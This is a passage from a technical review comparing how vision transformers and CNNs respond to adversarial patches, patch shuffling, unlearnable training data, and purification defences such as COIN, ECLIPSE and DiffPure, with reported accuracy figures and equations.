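With one attacked token, the standard ViT outperformed both ResNets, reversing the 2021 result. With more attacked tokens, the CNNs generally did better. CLIP ViT had tolerated shuffled patches almost as well as human volunteers, but CLIP models were vulnerable to even a single attacked token, so tolerance of shuffling evidently does not imply resistance to attacked patches.

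Swin shifts its attention windows between layers. Joshi, Akula and colleagues call the resulting overlap patch merging and attribute Swin's robustness to it. They trained versions with different shifts, and the results suggest that overlap helps, though more overlap is not always better. Accuracy under attacks with 16-pixel patches rose from 33.52% with no shift to 42.49% with a shift of 2, then fell to 38.07% with a shift of 3. Clean accuracy rose by about one point.

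### Strength and concentration of the damage

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, examined when the ranking between ViTs and CNNs changes. They varied how strongly an attack could alter pixels and how widely it could spread the changes. The table gives accuracy on attacked images:

| Permitted change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, at most 8 of 255 brightness levels | 66.83% | 51.16% |
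| One patch, at most 64 levels | 30.77% | 29.17% |
| One patch, at most 128 levels | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| 0.5% of pixels, all in one patch | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere in the image | 3.57% | 0.16% |

DeiT-S did better than ResNet-50 when the changes were weak or scattered, but worse when they were strong and confined to one patch. The limit on the number of altered pixels is the same in the last two rows, so the ranking reverses only because of how those pixels are distributed.

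Training may explain part of the ViT's advantage against weak changes, because Fu and colleagues used publicly released models trained with different recipes. When Gu and colleagues limited changes within one patch to roughly the same 8 levels, they fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and the matched ResNet50 on 2.9%. Joshi and colleagues (2021) also found no general ViT advantage. When they altered five patches by at most one brightness level, accuracy was 15.28% for the ViT and 31.22% for ResNet-50.

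*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one token can capture so much attention. In many trained models, the queries form one cluster and the keys another. A key that moves into the query cluster matches nearly all the queries. Large learned weights make this easier by turning a modest change in a token into a large change in its key. In the first layer of ViT-B, the combined query and key matrices stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

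They also argue that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of ViTs. Attention weights close to 0 or 1 respond little to small changes in score, so standard attacks tended to work through the values. The Attention-Fool attack also targets the attention scores. With one patch in the top left corner, it lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 0.1%, compared with 3.1% under a standard attack. It lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 82.0% to 13.1%, while ResNet50 kept 49.0% under the standard attack.

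Placing the patch in a corner favours the CNN in this comparison. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre fooled ResNets most often, even when the object was in a corner, whereas position made little difference to DeiT.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A patch designed for another network can affect a ViT much like natural damage does. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested ten networks on patches that other researchers had optimised against three older CNNs. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 85.10% to 82.68%, and ResNet-50's fell from 82.70% to 60.85%. With impulse noise added, the ViT's accuracy was 62.84% and ResNet-50's was 12.49%. Their comparison does not include images with noise alone, so it cannot separate the effect of the noise from its interaction with the patch. It also provides little evidence about patches designed for ViTs.

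*Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of realistic adversarial patches, adapted an attack designed for CNNs and reported success rates from 40.04% to over 99% on differently pre-trained ViTs. The lowest rate suggests that larger and more varied training data can help ViTs resist the attack, but the study did not test this separately.

*DRIFT* (2026) measured attention directly in a model that controls a robot. An adversarial patch covered about 3.5% of the image tokens from one camera. Before the attack, that region received 1.7% of the attention from the token for the word "bowl" to the image. During a failed attempt to grasp the bowl, it received 28–33%. This is clearer evidence of captured attention than the pixel influence measured in DeiT, although it comes from a single attempt.

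*Corrupting Attention* (2026) introduces an attack on attention in object detectors that needs no visible patch. The attack makes faint changes instead of creating a single token that attracts all the others. Looking for one prominent patch would therefore not catch every attack on attention.

### Training attention to remain stable

In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) tried to train attention to be less sensitive to corrupted patches. They used RVT and FAN, two ViT designs already intended to be robust.

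During training, a small second network selects 10% of the patches in each image, and random noise replaces them. The classifier processes the original and the damaged image, and training penalises differences between their features after each attention block. If $F_l$ denotes the features after block *l* of *L*, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert F_l(x)-F_l(\hat{x})\rVert^2$$

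The classifier learns to reduce this penalty while still labelling the original image correctly. The second network learns to increase it by selecting the patches whose removal disrupts the classifier most, which often cover a key part of the object, such as a dog's eyes. The training never compares attention maps directly, but more stable features in one block should make attention in the next more stable.

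For one example image, the average similarity between the attention maps of the original and damaged versions rose from 0.43 to 0.91, and similarity also increased across the ImageNet validation set. The gains in accuracy were much smaller. RVT-S's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 92.35% to 94.14%. RVT-B's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 32.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and from 82.6% to 82.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Unstable attention therefore seems to explain only part of the harm from corruption.

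On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of corruption, the method lowered the error score of FAN-B-Hybrid from 46.1 to 44.5 with carefully chosen patches, but only to 45.6 with randomly chosen ones. The score also improved on corruptions other than noise, although noise was the only corruption used in this step.

### Filter and purifier artefacts

A filter or purifier usually alters an image without searching for changes that mislead the classifier, so its artefacts should act more like natural corruption than like an attack. ViTs have a small advantage under such corruption in the closest matched comparison. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with the same recipe as their ViTs and tested both on corrupted CIFAR images. The ResNet50 lost 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 on CIFAR-100, while DeiT-S lost 6.3 and 11.1.

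But blur, compression and diffusion purification usually affect the whole image, so they leave no intact patches for the model to attend to. In the patch experiments, the ViTs' lead shrank when no patches were intact.

The effect of a corrupted patch also depends on how much of its original content survives. Guo and colleagues damaged 10% of the patches in one photograph in different ways and recorded RVT-Ti's confidence in the correct class. Confidence fell from 63.8% to 61.3% when they added severe noise to the patches, to 17.3% when they replaced the patches with noise, and to 3.1% when they made adversarial changes. They suggest that noisy patches keep enough content for the model to relate them to their neighbours. A purifier may therefore do little harm if it slightly softens a patch, but could do far more, even without an attacker, if it replaces the patch with unrelated content.

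Artefacts may also affect ViTs in ways that patch experiments miss. According to the survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), ViTs tolerate local texture noise better than CNNs but are more vulnerable to changes in the phase of an image's frequency components, which determines where structures appear in the image.

Direct evidence on how filtering changes attention is limited. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, measured how widely a ViT-B/16 spread its attention on original and blurred photographs. The difference changed sign between the early and later layers, so blur broadened attention in some layers and narrowed it in others. It is unclear which layers narrowed, because the paper interprets the sign inconsistently. The study did not include a CNN.

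A purifier can also leave part of an attack in place, and that part may still mislead the model, as the attacker designed it to. *DRIFT* tested JPEG compression as a defence in the robot experiments. On one set of tasks, the attack still succeeded 16–21% of the time under the strongest compression.

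## Training on shuffled or purified images

Most of the experiments so far trained networks on intact photographs and used disturbed ones only for testing. A ViT that fails such a test may need the relations between patches, or it may fail only because its training included no images with those relations disrupted. Training on disturbed images helps distinguish these explanations. It also matters in practice because some defences purify the training data instead of the images given to a finished model.

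### A ViT trained only on shuffled images

In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) altered photographs in three ways. They shuffled square blocks at random, rotated each block by a random multiple of 90°, or filled the centre of the image with blocks from its edges. In the main experiments, the block borders followed the model's patch grid, so no model patch mixed content from different parts of the photograph.

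ViTs trained on normal photographs still recognised many of these images, often with high confidence. A ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k scored 84.1% on ordinary photographs and 57.8% on photographs shuffled in 32-pixel blocks, which form a 12×12 grid at the 384-pixel width used for fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues judged by eye that most of the disturbed images were hard for people to recognise, but did not test volunteers. With a coarser 6×6 grid, volunteers in Burgert and colleagues' study kept 76.3% of their accuracy, although they chose from only 16 broad categories.

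Qin and colleagues also tried 24-pixel blocks, which cut through many of the model's patches. The ViT's accuracy fell to 32.9%, but a comparable CNN reached only 9.2%. In the SSDI study, however, a ResNet-50 slightly outperformed ViT-B/16 when 28-pixel blocks cut through the patches. The two CNNs may have been trained differently, and differences in training had a large effect in other shuffling tests.

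The researchers then trained a ViT-B/16 only on shuffled images, keeping the correct labels and all other training settings, and tested it on unaltered photographs. It reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, 5 points below the normally trained model. Random shuffling removes any stable link between a block's content and its position, so this model had to learn mainly from each block's content and from similarities between blocks.

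In the SSDI study, a normally trained ViT-B/16 lost 44 points when 16-pixel shuffling put its patches in the wrong positions. Much of that loss probably reflects a mismatch between training and testing. The model had learned to use position because position was reliable in its training images, but a ViT that learns without reliable positions can still classify most ImageNet photographs.

Shuffled training reduced accuracy more on unfamiliar kinds of images. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, the model scored 17 points below the normal ViT, which is nearly half the normal ViT's score. A cartoon dog keeps the outline of a dog but not the texture of its fur, so a model trained without whole outlines has little information to recognize it by.

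A test on images with mismatched shape and texture supports this explanation. Each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched the shape or the texture, ViTs trained only on disturbed images chose the texture more often than the normal ViT, by 4.9 to 31.1 points depending on the disturbance.

### What high accuracy reveals about the features

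Qin and colleagues call the features that survive shuffling "useful but non-robust", and this description follows from the ImageNet and ImageNet-R results. They also argue that ViTs rely heavily on features that do not indicate the class to a person. This claim is less secure, because a block can contain a dog's eye or a piece of zebra skin, which means something to a person too. The experiment shows that a ViT can reach high accuracy on ImageNet without having learned how the parts of an object fit together.

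Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on the arrangement of patches. Attention maps can also be misleading. Qin and colleagues show two ImageNet-R images that a standard ViT misclassified even though it attended to the right object. In one case, it labelled a starfish as an ocarina because of a local resemblance.

### Training a ViT to reject shuffled images

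If a ViT relies too much on features that survive shuffling, training might discourage it from using them. Ordinary data augmentation gives an altered image the same label as the original, which teaches a network to ignore the alteration. Qin and colleagues did the reverse with negative augmentation. They added a disturbed copy of each training image and penalised the model for treating it like the original.

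The total loss is the usual classification loss plus λ times a loss on the disturbed copies, where λ was 1.5 in most runs. Let $f(x)$ be the model's list of class probabilities for the original image, $f(\tilde{x})$ the list for the disturbed copy, and *K* the number of classes. The two main versions of the additional loss, for one image, are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(\tilde{x}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{2} = -\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\rVert_2$$

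The uniform loss trains the model to make uncertain predictions on disturbed images, because it is lowest when every class gets the same probability. With two classes, it is 0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.20 for 0.9 and 0.1. The second loss rewards any difference between the predictions for the original image and its disturbed copy, so it can reward a confident wrong prediction. If the model predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for the original, predicting 0.5 and 0.5 for the copy gives a distance of 0.57, while predicting 0.1 and 0.9 gives 1.13.

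The table shows accuracy with and without this training, including on ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) and ImageNet-C (corrupted ones).

| ViT-B/16 training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 77.6% | 6.7% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Basic, plus rotated blocks with uniform loss | 78.2% | 7.0% | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 79.1% | 7.2% | 55.2% | 23.0% |
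| Ordinary, plus shuffled blocks with uniform loss | 79.3% | 7.7% | 56.2% | 23.4% |
| Ordinary, plus shuffled blocks with distance loss | 78.9% | 7.5% | 55.6% | 22.6% |
| Ordinary, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 84.4% | 28.7% | 67.2% | 38.7% |
| The same, plus shuffled blocks with distance loss | 84.5% | 29.7% | 68.0% | 39.6% |

The gains on the three harder datasets are consistent but small, at most 1.6 points in this table, except for one result that fell by 0.4. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images rose more, from 74.6% to 77.0%. Adding a copy of each original image doubled the number of images the model processed in each training step. This increase does not explain the gains, because doubling the number of ordinary images per step lowered ImageNet accuracy from 77.6% to 76.0%.

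Accuracy on the disturbed images fell almost to chance. The same architecture can thus lose either a moderate part or nearly all of its accuracy under shuffling, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changes. A model that loses much of its accuracy under shuffling may even be slightly more robust to corruption.

Accuracy near chance does not prove that the model stopped using the features that survive shuffling. The model could instead have learned to detect the seams between blocks and give an uncertain answer whenever they appear, while classifying ordinary photographs much as before. The texture test suggests at least some real change in the features used, since the basic ViT-B/16 chose texture in 71.7% of cases and the version trained with rotated blocks did so in 66.5%.

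### One fixed rearrangement for every image

Qin and colleagues drew a new rearrangement for each image. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (*MLP-Mixer*, 2021) instead applied the same rearrangement to every image in training and testing. They trained a ResNet50 and Mixer-B/16, a patch-based network without attention, on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of 300 million images. To compare the two, they measured how well a simple classifier, given five examples of each class, could label ImageNet photographs from each network's features.

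"MLP-Mixer: An all-MLP Architecture for Vision" compares Mixer and a ResNet trained on images shuffled in two ways. The first method rearranged the 16×16 patches and scrambled the pixels within each patch, using the same scramble for every patch. Mixer learned exactly as well as it did from normal images, while the ResNet's accuracy dropped considerably. The second method shuffled the pixels across the whole image, which reduced accuracy by about 45% for Mixer and about 75% for the ResNet.

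Mixer's indifference to the first version has a simple mathematical reason. Let *x* be the pixels of one patch, *R* the matrix that scrambles them and *E* the matrix that turns a patch into a token. A network with the rearranged weights *ER*⊤ produces the original token from the scrambled patch:

$$(E R^{\top})(R x) = E x$$

The weights start out random, so training can reach the rearranged set as easily as the original. The same reasoning applies to the order of the patches, because Mixer learns a separate weight for each place in the grid. With a fixed rearrangement, the network can learn that the top left of the image is always in, say, the seventh place. If the rearrangement changes with every image, no single set of weights can undo it.

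Scattering all the pixels also uses one fixed rearrangement and destroys no information, yet it hurt Mixer. Each patch now holds 256 pixels from all over the photograph, scattered in a pattern that differs from patch to patch. Mixer applies the same matrix *E* to every patch, so one rearranged version of *E* cannot undo all the patterns. A ResNet depends even more on the normal layout, because it slides the same small filters over every group of neighbouring pixels.

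Tolstikhin and colleagues did not include a ViT, but much of the argument also applies to ViTs. A ViT also uses one matrix for all patches, and it learns its position embeddings during training. If every image has its patches in the same wrong order, the model can learn the embeddings in that order. A standard ViT should therefore learn as well as before from the first kind of rearranged image and lose accuracy on the second. This prediction is based on the architecture rather than on measurements.

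A rearrangement that would ruin a trained model's predictions may therefore be harmless if the same rearrangement is applied to every image during both training and use. In this test, the CNN depended more on the usual arrangement than the patch-based Mixer did, which is the opposite of what the claim about ViTs would suggest. But Mixer has no self-attention, so the test cannot show how rearrangement would affect a model that uses it.

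### Unlearnable examples

Purifying training data usually serves a different purpose from shuffling it. Purification mainly targets unlearnable examples, which are correctly labeled training images with faint changes that prevent a network from learning to classify normal images. A photographer might add such changes before posting pictures online, to stop a company from training on them. The same technique can be used to attack someone else's training data. Unlearnable examples typically make up the whole dataset and are meant to lower accuracy in general, whereas a backdoor needs only a few poisoned images and a trigger.

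If $\delta_i$ is the change to training image $x_i$, the person who protects or attacks the data tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta^*),y)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

The images are altered so that a network trained to classify them as accurately as possible makes large errors on normal images. A common method is to give all images of a class a similar faint pattern. The network learns the pattern, which is easier than learning what a dog looks like, for example, and fails when the pattern is absent.

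*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on normal CIFAR-10 images reached 94.57% accuracy. When trained separately on each of eight kinds of unlearnable example, it averaged 15.69%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

A purifier is meant to remove the pattern before training, and the trained network then classifies unpurified images. Any harm to a ViT would therefore come from training on altered images. Its attention could adapt to them but might then fit normal photographs less well.

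### COIN's random interpolation

*Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets with Pixel-based Image Transformations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced COIN to counter an unlearnable dataset called CUDA. CUDA applies the same filter to all images in a class and a different filter to each class. If all classes share one filter, a network can still reach more than 90% accuracy, so the harm comes from the link between filter and class. COIN is meant to weaken this link by randomly distorting every image, which makes the filters' effects vary within a class and look more alike across classes.

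For a single row of pixels, COIN draws a random offset $s_i$ between −α and α for each pixel *i*. It splits the offset into a whole number $m_i$ and a remainder $n_i$, and replaces the pixel with a mixture of two others:

$$x'_i = (1-n_i)\,x_{i+m_i} + n_i\,x_{i+m_i+1}$$

With an offset of 1.3, for example, the new value is 70% of the pixel one place to the right plus 30% of the pixel two places to the right. Positions past the end of the row wrap around to the start. For whole images, COIN mixes neighbouring pixels in two dimensions. Wang and colleagues set α to 2, so the offsets are smaller than 2 pixels.

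COIN's effect on the relations between a ViT's patches would depend on the size of the original image. In a 224-pixel photograph with 16×16 patches, about 12% of each patch's content would come from a neighbouring patch, if the horizontal and vertical offsets are independent. If a developer applied COIN to a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and then enlarged it to 224 pixels, the offsets would grow to as much as 14 pixels and the share would rise to about two thirds. Even then, content would move only into adjacent patches and the overall layout would survive, which makes COIN much closer to a local blur than to shuffling.

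On CIFAR-10 images altered by CUDA, COIN raised average accuracy over four networks from 24.92% to 72.41%. The best alternative, adversarial training, reached 47.04%. On 224-pixel images from 100 ImageNet classes, COIN raised the average only from 22.60% to 37.48%, barely above adversarial training at 36.60%. As the researchers increased α, accuracy rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to damaged image features and do not mention relations between patches as a cause.

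### ECLIPSE's diffusion step

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed *ECLIPSE* for unlearnable examples made with small additive changes. The method adds random noise to each training image, then removes it with a diffusion model. They prove that adding noise never increases the difference between the distributions of altered and normal images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Enough noise removes the planted pattern, but it also removes detail from the photograph.

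A diffusion model normally needs a large set of clean training images, which a defender with a poisoned dataset is unlikely to have. ECLIPSE trains its diffusion model on several copies of a small clean set, equal to 4% of the training data for CIFAR-10. After the diffusion step, it turns each image grey with a probability of 40% and adds a little more noise.

Adding these last steps to diffusion raised a ResNet18's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.18% to 83.82% across eight kinds of unlearnable example. Diffusion worked poorly against smooth patterns of colour, which the noise covers slowly. Against one such pattern, accuracy was 27.45% with diffusion alone and 82.80% with all the steps.

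The researchers also varied the number of steps over which diffusion adds noise. Increasing it from 50 to 100 raised accuracy against SEP, a pattern that is hard to remove, from 55.07% to 82.85%. Against AR, which is easier to remove, the same increase lowered accuracy from 88.27% to 87.32%, and 150 steps lowered it to 84.37%. Adding more noise than is needed to remove the pattern therefore reduces accuracy somewhat, which the researchers again attribute to damage to image features.

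### Recovery by architecture

The next table compares the accuracy of different networks after training on purified CIFAR-10 images. D-VAE, the purifier by Yu and colleagues, compresses and rebuilds each image with a neural network and also estimates the planted pattern to subtract it. The figures for D-VAE and ECLIPSE are averages over several attacks, while those for COIN cover only the CUDA attack.

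| Purifier | Network | Purified normal images | Purified unlearnable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-VAE | ResNet-18 | 93.29% | 90.01% |
| D-VAE | ResNet-50 | 93.08% | 89.58% |
| D-VAE | DenseNet-121 | 93.73% | 89.98% |
| D-VAE | MobileNet-V2 | 83.61% | 80.66% |
| ECLIPSE | ResNet18 | 90.43% | 83.69% |
| ECLIPSE | VGG19 | 88.58% | 82.08% |
| COIN | ResNet18 | | 71.90% |
| COIN | VGG16 | | 73.65% |
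| COIN | DenseNet121 | | 70.45% |
| COIN | MobileNetV2 | | 73.63% |

All of these networks are CNNs, and neither COIN nor ECLIPSE was tested on a ViT, so the results cannot show whether a ViT recovers less accuracy. Neither paper reports an experiment on attention.

A ViT with low accuracy after purification would need to be compared with the same ViT trained on normal images. In the D-VAE results, MobileNet-V2 ended about 9 points below the other networks after purification. This gap doesn't show that purification failed, because MobileNet-V2 was about 10 points behind even when trained on images that had never carried a harmful pattern. Its accuracy after purification was 2.95 points lower than with those images, the smallest drop of the four networks.

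Purifying unaltered images lowered the CNNs' accuracy by a similar amount. With ECLIPSE, clean accuracy fell by 4.4 to 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 for all five networks tested, and by about 5 points on ImageNet for both ResNet18 and DenseNet121. A much larger drop for a ViT under the same conditions would support the claim.

Pre-training would also have to match, because unequal pre-training could make either the purifier or the architecture look better than it is. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that a pre-trained ResNet-18 resists unlearnable examples much better if its early layers stay fixed during further training. Without purification, accuracy on images altered with one method was 13.91% with no layers fixed, 79.27% with the first two of four blocks fixed, and 12.41% with the last two fixed.

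Accuracy may also recover only slightly because the purifier left the harmful pattern in place. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary faint changes with shifts in brightness and colour that diffusion purifiers such as ECLIPSE remove less well. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes a method that keeps accuracy lower than competing methods do under three defences, including D-VAE. Older methods still hold up poorly against such defences. In CIFAR-10 tests reported in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), a diffusion purifier and a set of simple compressions each restored accuracy to more than 80% against every method tested.

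### Purification and patch relations

The stronger claim is that purification breaks the tight correlations between patches that self-attention needs. Neither COIN nor ECLIPSE tests this, although both alter every training image.

Dou and colleagues use similar wording, but to describe attacks. They measured how much an attack changes the semantic relations between patches, and tracked this measure through repeated rounds of purification on 100 attacked CIFAR-10 images. With the more robust version of their purifier, the measure started higher and then fell substantially. In that experiment, purification reduced the disturbance the attack had caused. They did not measure how purification affects these relations in unattacked images.

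## Filtering, compression and diffusion purification

Most purifiers run in front of a network already trained on ordinary photographs, so the network has not adapted to purified images as it could have by training on them. Such a purifier can fail to remove an attack, or it can damage unattacked photographs. The claim that purification harms ViTs more than CNNs is about damage to unattacked photographs, but one of the main comparisons of simple filters measured only how well they undid an attack.

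### Simple filters on attacked images

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ten networks with PGD and then tried to undo the attack with five filters. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that every network had classified correctly. The attack could change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.

Three of the filters mainly affect fine detail. The median filter gives each pixel the median value of the 3×3 pixels around it. JPEG compression, here at quality 65, discards detail that people barely notice. Cropping cuts 2 pixels from every edge and enlarges the rest to the original size. The other two filters smooth an image while keeping its main contours. Non-local means averages similar 7×7-pixel blocks within a 23-pixel window, and total variation minimisation replaces the image with a similar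 one that varies less between neighbouring pixels.

The researchers compared plain ViTs and CNNs with hybrids, which process neighbouring pixels or tokens together before the main Transformer layers. One hybrid takes its patches from a ResNet's feature map, and another, T2T-ViT, repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens. The table gives the percentage of attacked photographs that six of the networks classified correctly.

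| Network | Type | No filter | Median | JPEG | Cropping | Non-local means | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Plain ViT | 0.5% | 2.8% | 9.8% | 3.6% | 64.1% | 41.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | Plain ViT | 1.2% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 6.3% | 66.8% | 41.4% |
| ViT-B/16 with ResNet stage | Hybrid | 0.0% | 3.3% | 42.5% | 1.9% | 87.7% | 65.9% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | Hybrid | 0.4% | 47.7% | 76.1% | 32.6% | 81.9% | 78.8% |
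| ResNet50 | CNN | 1.3% | 38.6% | 72.1% | 13.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| VGG16 | CNN | 0.4% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 0.6% | 45.0% | 42.3% |

JPEG compression restored ResNet50 to 72.1% but ViT-B/16 only to 9.8%. Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that plain ViTs do not respond to defences that mainly reduce high frequencies, which carry an image's fine detail. The difference between CNNs and ViTs is not consistent, because VGG16, a CNN, gained almost nothing from the median filter or cropping. The models were also trained differently, since the plain ViTs were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, while T2T-ViT and the CNNs learned only from the main ImageNet dataset.

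Non-local means helped plain ViTs a great deal, more than any other filter did, and brought ViT-B/16 within 9 points of ResNet50. The filter's window is wider than a model patch, so it often mixes pixels from different patches. The gain is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that ViTs are especially vulnerable to any processing that crosses patch borders.

The result also depends on the attack. Median filtering and cropping worked against an attack that changes only a few pixels and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest overall change that fools the network. An attacker who knows about the filters can also design the attack to survive them. When Aldahdooh and colleagues did this with the PGD attack, accuracy after JPEG compression fell to 5.2% for ViT-B/16, 14.6% for ResNet50 and 29.9% for T2T-ViT-24.

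The study applied these filters only to attacked photographs, so its figures don't show how much filtering reduces clean accuracy. Median filtering raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on the attacked photographs from 0.5% to only 2.8%. The filter may have left the attack intact, or it may have erased useful content along with the attack. Testing the same filters on unattacked photographs would distinguish between these explanations.

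Every network started at 100% on these photographs, and ViT-B/16 still classified 64.1% correctly after both an attack and non-local means filtering. If the filter harms unattacked photographs no more than attacked ones, it lowers ViT-B/16's accuracy on unattacked photographs by at most about 36 points. The same reasoning gives a limit of 27 points for ResNet50. The true losses could be far smaller, and either network could have the larger loss.

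### A frequency explanation

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attribute the weak effect of such filters to ViTs learning fewer high-frequency features than CNNs do. An attack on a ViT would then have to work partly through lower frequencies, which a filter that removes fine detail leaves in place. This explanation does not involve relations between patches.

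To test how sensitive networks are to different frequencies, they computed a PGD attack and kept only part of the perturbation. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. If $x_0$ is the original photograph, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the attacked one and *M* a mask that keeps some of the patterns and deletes the others, the image they tested was

$$x_{\text{freq}} = x_0 + \mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\left(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{adv}} - x_0)\right)$$

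The mask applies only to the perturbation, so the photograph keeps all its detail. The low-frequency mask keeps 32×32 of the 224×224 patterns, about 2%, and the high-frequency mask keeps 192×192. The table shows accuracy when the full attack could change each pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range. Without a mask, this attack reduced the accuracy of every network listed to below 2%.

| Network | Type | No attack | Low frequencies of the attack | High frequencies of the attack |
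|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Plain ViT | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | Plain ViT | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B/16 with ResNet stage | Hybrid | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | Hybrid | 82.2% | 77.7% | 8.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | CNN | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |

The low-frequency part of the attack lowered accuracy by only about 5 points for the hybrids, but by 20 and 29 points for the plain ViTs. This matches the difference that Aldahdooh and colleagues found. A filter that removes the high-frequency part of an attack protects a hybrid but leaves a plain ViT with a perturbation that still works. The two versions of ViT-B/16 are the best evidence that the early layers matter, since adding a ResNet stage lowered accuracy under the high-frequency attack from 33.4% to 7.3%.

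This explanation does not fit all the results. The low-frequency part of the attack lowered ResNet50-32x4d's accuracy by 19 points, nearly as much as ViT-B/16's, yet in the filter experiment JPEG compression restored this CNN's accuracy to 77.5%. JPEG at quality 65 removes much less than 98% of the patterns, so the middle frequencies may account for the difference. Aldahdooh and colleagues also found that attacks on a ResNet concentrate their energy in low frequencies, while attacks on ViTs spread it across the whole range, which suggests that a filter that removes fine detail should have worked worse on the ResNet. However, the energy at a frequency need not match its effect on the network, which the experiment by Shao and colleagues measures more directly.

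### How diffusion purification works

Diffusion purification relies on a model that has learned what photographs normally look like, whereas a simple filter applies the same rule to every image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known version, DiffPure, which is designed to protect existing classifiers without retraining them.

DiffPure first adds random noise to the input. If $x_a$ is the attacked image and $\epsilon$ is noise drawn separately for every pixel and colour channel, the noisy image is

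$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t^*) = \exp\left(-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds\right)$$

The defender chooses the noise level $t^*$ between 0 and 1, and the function $\beta$ sets how quickly noise replaces the image. The image is unchanged at $t^* = 0$, where α is 1, and is almost entirely noise at $t^* = 1$.

For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.15. With the usual schedule, in which β rises from 0.1 to 20, this makes α about 0.79, so the purifier multiplies the image by 0.89 and the noise by 0.46. Relative to the image's original contrast, the noise has a standard deviation of about 66 brightness levels out of 255. This is much larger than the attack in their ImageNet tests, which changed each pixel by at most 4 levels.

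The purifier then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates how to change the noisy image so that it looks more like a photograph with slightly less noise. The purifier makes a small change in that direction, adds a little fresh noise and repeats until it reaches $t = 0$. With Nie and colleagues' step size, this takes 150 steps at a noise level of 0.15. The classifier then labels the result. Purifying and classifying one ImageNet photograph took 17 seconds on their hardware, compared with 0.06 seconds for ResNet-50 alone.

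Neither stage uses the classifier's patch grid. The denoising network processes the image as a whole, so neighbouring patches should still fit together. For both ViTs and CNNs, the main risk is that the restored details differ from the original ones.

### How much noise to add

Choosing the noise level involves the same trade-off as in ECLIPSE. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), too much noise removes an image's meaning, and too little leaves the attack in place.

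Nie and colleagues prove a limit on how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can lie from the original image $x$. Let $\lVert\epsilon_a\rVert$ be the size of the attack. If the denoising network's estimates stay within a fixed bound, then with high probability

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert \le \lVert\epsilon_a\rVert + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

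where $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on the noise level. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, which reflects the increasing damage to the photograph. The limit never falls below the size of the attack, so it cannot prove that purification brings an image closer to the original. Evidence for that has to come from experiments.

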